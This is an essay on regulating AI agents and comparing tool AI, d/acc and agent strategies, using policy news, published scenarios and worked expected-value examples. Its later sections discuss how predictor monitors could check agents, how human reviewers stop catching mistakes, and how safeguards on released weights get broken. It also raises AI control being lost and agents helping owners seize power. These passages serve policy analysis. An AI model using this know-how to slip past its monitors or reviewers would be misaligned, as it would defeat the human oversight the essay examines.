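British regulators have come closer to regulating the change from tool to agent. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, they asked companies to check both the original version of such products and any later changes against the law. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that adding a new action or reducing human oversight can change which rules apply. For example, a program that explains a family's spending might need a financial licence once it starts applying for loans.

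The United States relies on a mix of state laws and industry-specific rules (Mayer Brown, *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance*, 2026). In June, Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act, which would require shopping agents and similar assistants to act in their users' interests and let users limit or withdraw an agent's authority. Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) calls it the first draft federal law on the power of such agents, but it concerns consumer protection, not catastrophic risk.

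Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed a law that would let a court stop a model that threatens more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also reports that Italy has introduced prison sentences of up to five years, or eight where state security is at risk, for failing to ensure that AI systems are safe and under human oversight. Italian courts assume that AI caused a victim's harm unless the company shows otherwise.

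Bengio wants to go much further. In a November 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called for an urgent stop to developing ever more capable systems that people may be unable to control. The Hugging Face breach had convinced him that serious harm could come sooner than he expected. He wants to start with the computing used to train new models, which he says makes up most of the total. He also warns that models can leak and that rivals can copy training methods. He did not specify what form the regulation should take.

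A limit on training wouldn't require a legal definition of an agent, but it could stop Bengio from training Scientist AI at full scale. Regulators could exempt his project only if they could confirm that its predictor had no goals, and they can't confirm that for a large language model with any existing measure of goal-directedness.

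## Conditions under which each approach is thought safer

How much people would give up under a limit on AI training depends partly on what they could still do with AI below the limit. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes two futures for 2035 in which people do well without racing to AGI. In one they rely on powerful tools, and in the other they follow d/acc. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios after interviewing experts and published them in August 2025. The Foresight Institute offers them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

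### Two futures without a race to AGI

The Tool AI future assumes that narrow, controllable systems can deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. Developers make these systems more powerful without giving them much agency, and people keep making the decisions. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay citizens a dividend. Poverty remains a problem in the scenario. Dividends could replace some lost wages, but as Kulveit and colleagues warned, they could not replace the influence people lose.

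The d/acc future assumes that local defences can pay for themselves. Communities own solar panels and batteries that earn money from the national grid in normal times, then disconnect and run alone when the grid fails, so a cyberattack on the grid would do less harm. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. The scenario's main acknowledged weakness is that only rich communities could afford several days of backup power.

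A reader of the Foresight Institute's launch post thought that batteries were still far too expensive for storing days of electricity and that farming under artificial light wasted energy. *The d/acc Ecosystem* (Owocki and Schmachtenberger, 2026) adds that d/acc needs money and a way to identify which technologies actually reduce harm. Owocki was one of the experts who contributed to the scenario. If local defences need subsidies, they will depend on the governments and large donors that decentralisation was supposed to make less important.

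The institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions, open until 2030, about milestones in both scenarios. One Metaculus forecast suggests that companies are unlikely to choose the tool path voluntarily. In July 2026, 96 forecasters gave a 10% chance of "yes" on the question *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* OpenAI later called for keeping advanced training off the live internet, which would restrict what a model can reach more than how much it decides for itself.

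### Preferring tools and banning agents

According to the Tool AI scenario, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". These experts were a selected group, and people who thought the whole idea was mistaken may have been less likely to take part. The institute names 13 contributors to each scenario, and those for Tool AI include Aguirre, who campaigns for it.

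The reader who doubted the batteries had also informally surveyed two discussion sites. Banning AI agents had little support on LessWrong and received one vote out of 39 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Even if those 39 people had been a random sample of the forum's users, true support could plausibly have been as high as 13%.

The two results are compatible because the surveys asked about a permanent ban, while the experts described what they would like in the near term. Someone could want ten years of tools followed by agents, and so object to a permanent ban on agents. Someone else could prefer tools but doubt that any government could enforce a ban. Erkers replied that her interviewees had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that preserved the option of building AGI later, and that they might have answered differently if she had asked about making it permanent.

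### Five European scenarios

In *The future of AI* (July 2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary in how fast AI improves and in whether one dominant developer or several competing ones build the most advanced systems. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advanced AI* that they chose the scenarios by consulting experts and by morphological analysis, which lists the possible values of each uncertain factor and considers how they combine.

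In the Plateau scenario, progress slows and many people run their own small models. A leading company then makes one last huge attempt to build a reliable agent. In the first ending, the attempt fails. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services have strong defences, and most people have time to adapt.

In the second ending the attempt succeeds, and four months later a rival publishes the weights of a similar model. The rival adds safeguards against harmful fine-tuning and withholds the scaffold that would make the model a reliable agent. Volunteers quickly write their own scaffold, and by December 2027 a research group has broken the safeguards. Criminals then overwhelm small companies and local governments with automated attacks. Governments ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but nobody can recall the copies already in use.

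The two endings differ in how capable the agents are and how well potential victims have prepared. Many parties have AI in both, so decentralisation alone doesn't explain why one goes well and the other badly. In another scenario, Big AI, the danger comes from centralisation. Faked videos lead the United States to restrict open models, a few companies take over the market, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them.

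These scenarios are stories, so a bad ending in one is not evidence that such an outcome is likely. Plateau is also partly out of date, because it has progress levelling off by late 2026, when the leading models were already too capable for METR's tests to measure. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a similar exercise by the UK government, warns that the future may combine elements of all its scenarios. Comparing the approaches one condition at a time is therefore more useful.

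### Time before AGI

A long wait before AGI favours tools and d/acc because both take time to prepare. Governments have to pass laws, companies have to secure their software, and builders have to install air filters. Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be decades to do this, but the critics Buterin took most seriously in *d/acc* thought there might be only about six years. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, though another listing on the site gave October 2032.

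A difference of two years could decide whether a defence works. In the earlier outbreak example, each case would lead to 1.2 more if staying at home were the only measure, and filters in every building would halve that number. If the benefit were proportional to the share of buildings with filters, the outbreak would shrink only once more than a third had them. If builders fitted filters in 8% of buildings a year from late 2026, coverage would reach 32% by November 2030, just too low to shrink the outbreak, and 47% by October 2032, which would be enough.

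If AGI is close, the most important measures are those that can start immediately, such as better control of the agents companies already run, or a pause to give the other approaches time. But a pause would be a disadvantage if careful developers waited while careless ones caught up.

### Success in aligning agents

If developers could reliably align agents, an agent might be safer than a tool for some work, because it could refuse a harmful job and respond to an attack at once. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to make this possible. Their results so far are mixed. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced all ten failures they worked on, but OpenAI had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Bengio concludes that people should keep control for now, as do Mitchell and colleagues.

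Successfully aligning agents would not settle who should own them. An agent that does exactly what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner wants to seize power, so better alignment could strengthen the case for having several owners.

### Offence and defence

Wide access is safer where people can easily defend themselves, as Buterin argues, and restricted access is safer where they can't. The answer can vary between uses of the same model: Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions about using open models to find software flaws and using them to make fake sexual images. If attackers already have an ability, restricting it mostly hurts defenders.

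The balance can also change without attackers becoming more skilful. In the Plateau scenario, the hacking agents' ideas are often shallow, but they make a huge number of attempts. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a criminal who makes ten has about a 1% chance of getting in, while an agent that makes a thousand has about a 63% chance. A small company that was safe because nobody had time to attack it would no longer be safe.

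### Enforceable limits

Tool AI is safer only if limits on building agents hold even for people who would gain by breaking them. Aguirre thinks governments can enforce such limits by controlling the supply of chips, while Gwern expects commercial and military pressure to erode them. If only the most careful developers obeyed, the others would continue building agents, and money spent on safer agents and better defences would do more good than the limits.

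Cheaper training could make a limit on computing unenforceable, while an agreement between the United States and China could make it much stronger. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre also calls for limits on access and guardrails outside the AI system. These could reduce the harm if limits on computing failed.

### Trust in central control

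Forethought and Buterin favour several developers because they fear what the head of a single project might do. Aguirre wants strict central limits but also calls concentration of power a real concern. A single project looks better to people who trust its leaders or think others could remove them. Several developers give little protection if one can gain a decisive lead, as Karnofsky expected.

Central control that nobody can undo also requires trusting leaders who haven't been chosen yet. Suppose a new leader takes over every four years and each has a 95% chance of being trustworthy. The chance that all ten leaders over 40 years are trustworthy is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Elections and courts can make one bad leader survivable, but only if they keep working when that leader controls the best AI.

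### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern expects people to give up their veto wherever it slows a system down, while Drexler thought strategic decisions could usually wait. The difference can be put as a rule. Waiting for a person's approval is worthwhile when

p × d × H > W,

where p is the chance that the proposed action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, H is the harm such an action would do, and W is the cost of waiting.

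The faster the work, the greater the loss from waiting for human review, which favours agents. If an action is irreversible, a mistake can do so much harm that the wait is worthwhile even in an emergency. But if reviewers approve everything without reading it, they catch no mistakes and the wait achieves nothing.

| Condition | Favoured if true | Favoured if false | What could reverse this |
|---|---|---|---|
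| AGI is many years away | Tools and d/acc | Control of existing agents, or a pause | Careless developers catch up during the wait |
| Developers can align agents reliably | Agents | Tools | Owners use obedient agents to seize power |
| Defence is cheaper than attack | Open weights and many developers | A few holders | Attackers already have the ability |
| Governments can enforce limits | Tools | Safer agents and distributed defence | Cheaper training defeats the limits, or an agreement between major powers strengthens them |
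| Whoever has central control is trustworthy and removable | One developer or a few | Several developers of similar strength | One developer gains a decisive lead |
| Waiting for a person costs little | Tools | Agents with narrow permissions | Reviewers stop catching mistakes, or an action is irreversible |

### Vaccine design and fast cyberattacks

Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine, and specialists need three days to review it before trials begin. The design has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and the specialists would catch half of such flaws. If they miss one, the trials will reveal it after 300 days and the work will have to start again. The review takes three days but saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 300 = 7.5 days. It is worth doing even if speed is all that matters, so tool AI suits this job.

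Suppose an intruder breaks into a hospital's computers at night. A defensive program is about to disconnect one machine, with a 5% chance that this is a mistake. An engineer would catch 80% of such mistakes, each of which costs $1,000, so asking her first would save $40 on average. But she needs 20 minutes to respond, and in that time the intruder will do another $50,000 of damage, so the program should act by itself.

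If the program is instead about to shut down the hospital's whole network, and a mistake would cost $5 million, asking the engineer first saves $200,000 on average. The program should then wait for her answer, despite the attack. The hospital therefore needs an agent that can disconnect a few machines without asking but must ask before doing anything larger. The limit matters because an attacker might trick the agent into disconnecting healthy machines.

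Knowledge that helps people design vaccines can also help them make a virus more dangerous, and defences against a new virus take a long time to prepare. There is therefore a case for keeping the most capable AI models of viruses with a few organisations that answer questions from many laboratories. The finished vaccine recipe could still be public, so that local factories could make the vaccine. If attackers already had a similar model, this restriction would mainly slow down the laboratories.

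A hospital's defensive model must keep working if an attack cuts its outside connection, so each hospital needs its own copy. The copy only has to recognise an intrusion and disconnect machines, which makes it much less useful to a criminal than a model that finds new flaws. If every hospital used the same model, one trick might work against all of them, so hospitals would be safer with a mix of models. Software makers do need the model that finds flaws, and should have it before it becomes public.

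### Combining the approaches

Tool AI and d/acc are easy to combine, since people can use tools and still distribute defence widely. Buterin recommends both. In the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers discussed how the two could be combined. Other combinations depend more on the conditions above.

Erkers thought most of her interviewees wanted tools now and agents later. Suppose that building advanced agents today carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that ten years of preparation would cut this to 4%. During the wait, a reckless developer might build such agents first, with a 25% risk. If the chance of that happening is 10%, the total risk of waiting is about 6%, compared with 10% for going ahead. With these numbers, waiting is safer only if the chance is below about 29%, so the plan depends on enforceable limits on building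 such agents.

Somebody also has to decide when the preparation is complete. Developers will want to finish early, and officials who would be blamed for a disaster may never agree that it is done. The parties could settle the tests in advance, but OpenAI found some of its agents' failures only by letting employees use them. Developers would therefore need permission to keep experimenting with agents in sealed settings during the wait. Chips could also accumulate in that time. If the world's stock doubled every year for five years, the first developer allowed past the limit could have 32 times as much computing power available, and its next model might be far more capable than its last.

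**Central control of the most dangerous models, with open access to the rest,** keeps many of the benefits of open weights if regulators can identify the dangerous models before release. The 10²⁶ FLOP limit in the Plateau scenario is simple to apply, but better training methods would gradually let smaller models do the same harm. Regulators could instead test what each model can do, and set different rules for viruses and for software flaws. The tests would have to include fine-tuning and a good scaffold, because outsiders supplied both within months in the scenario.

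The companies that build closed models shouldn't decide alone which models are too dangerous to publish, because they have a financial interest in the decision. In one scenario, closed developers end up selling small companies protection from attacks that open models made possible. Forethought's proposal to make the leading developer sell slightly weaker models to its rivals would reduce the advantage this gives closed developers.

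**Predictors that check agents.** LawZero wants a predictor without goals to judge each action that another company's agent proposes. The agent could keep most of its speed, and people would review only the doubtful cases. Suppose agents propose a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A predictor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones would let one harmful action through each day and send about 10,100 actions to people. At a minute each, about 21 people could review them in an eight-hour day, but more than 99% of the actions they read would be harmless. These reviewers would have the same reasons to stop paying attention as the official who reads thousands of good recommendations.

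The predictor's judgment must also be independent of the agent's. LawZero plans to begin with open-source models, and many agents may use the same ones, so the predictor could share the agent's blind spots. A hospital would also have to decide in advance how to handle urgent actions that the predictor stops while the engineer is asleep. If it always holds them until the engineer responds, an attacker can gain time by making the defender's actions look suspicious, but if it lets them go ahead after a minute, the predictor can only delay the agent.
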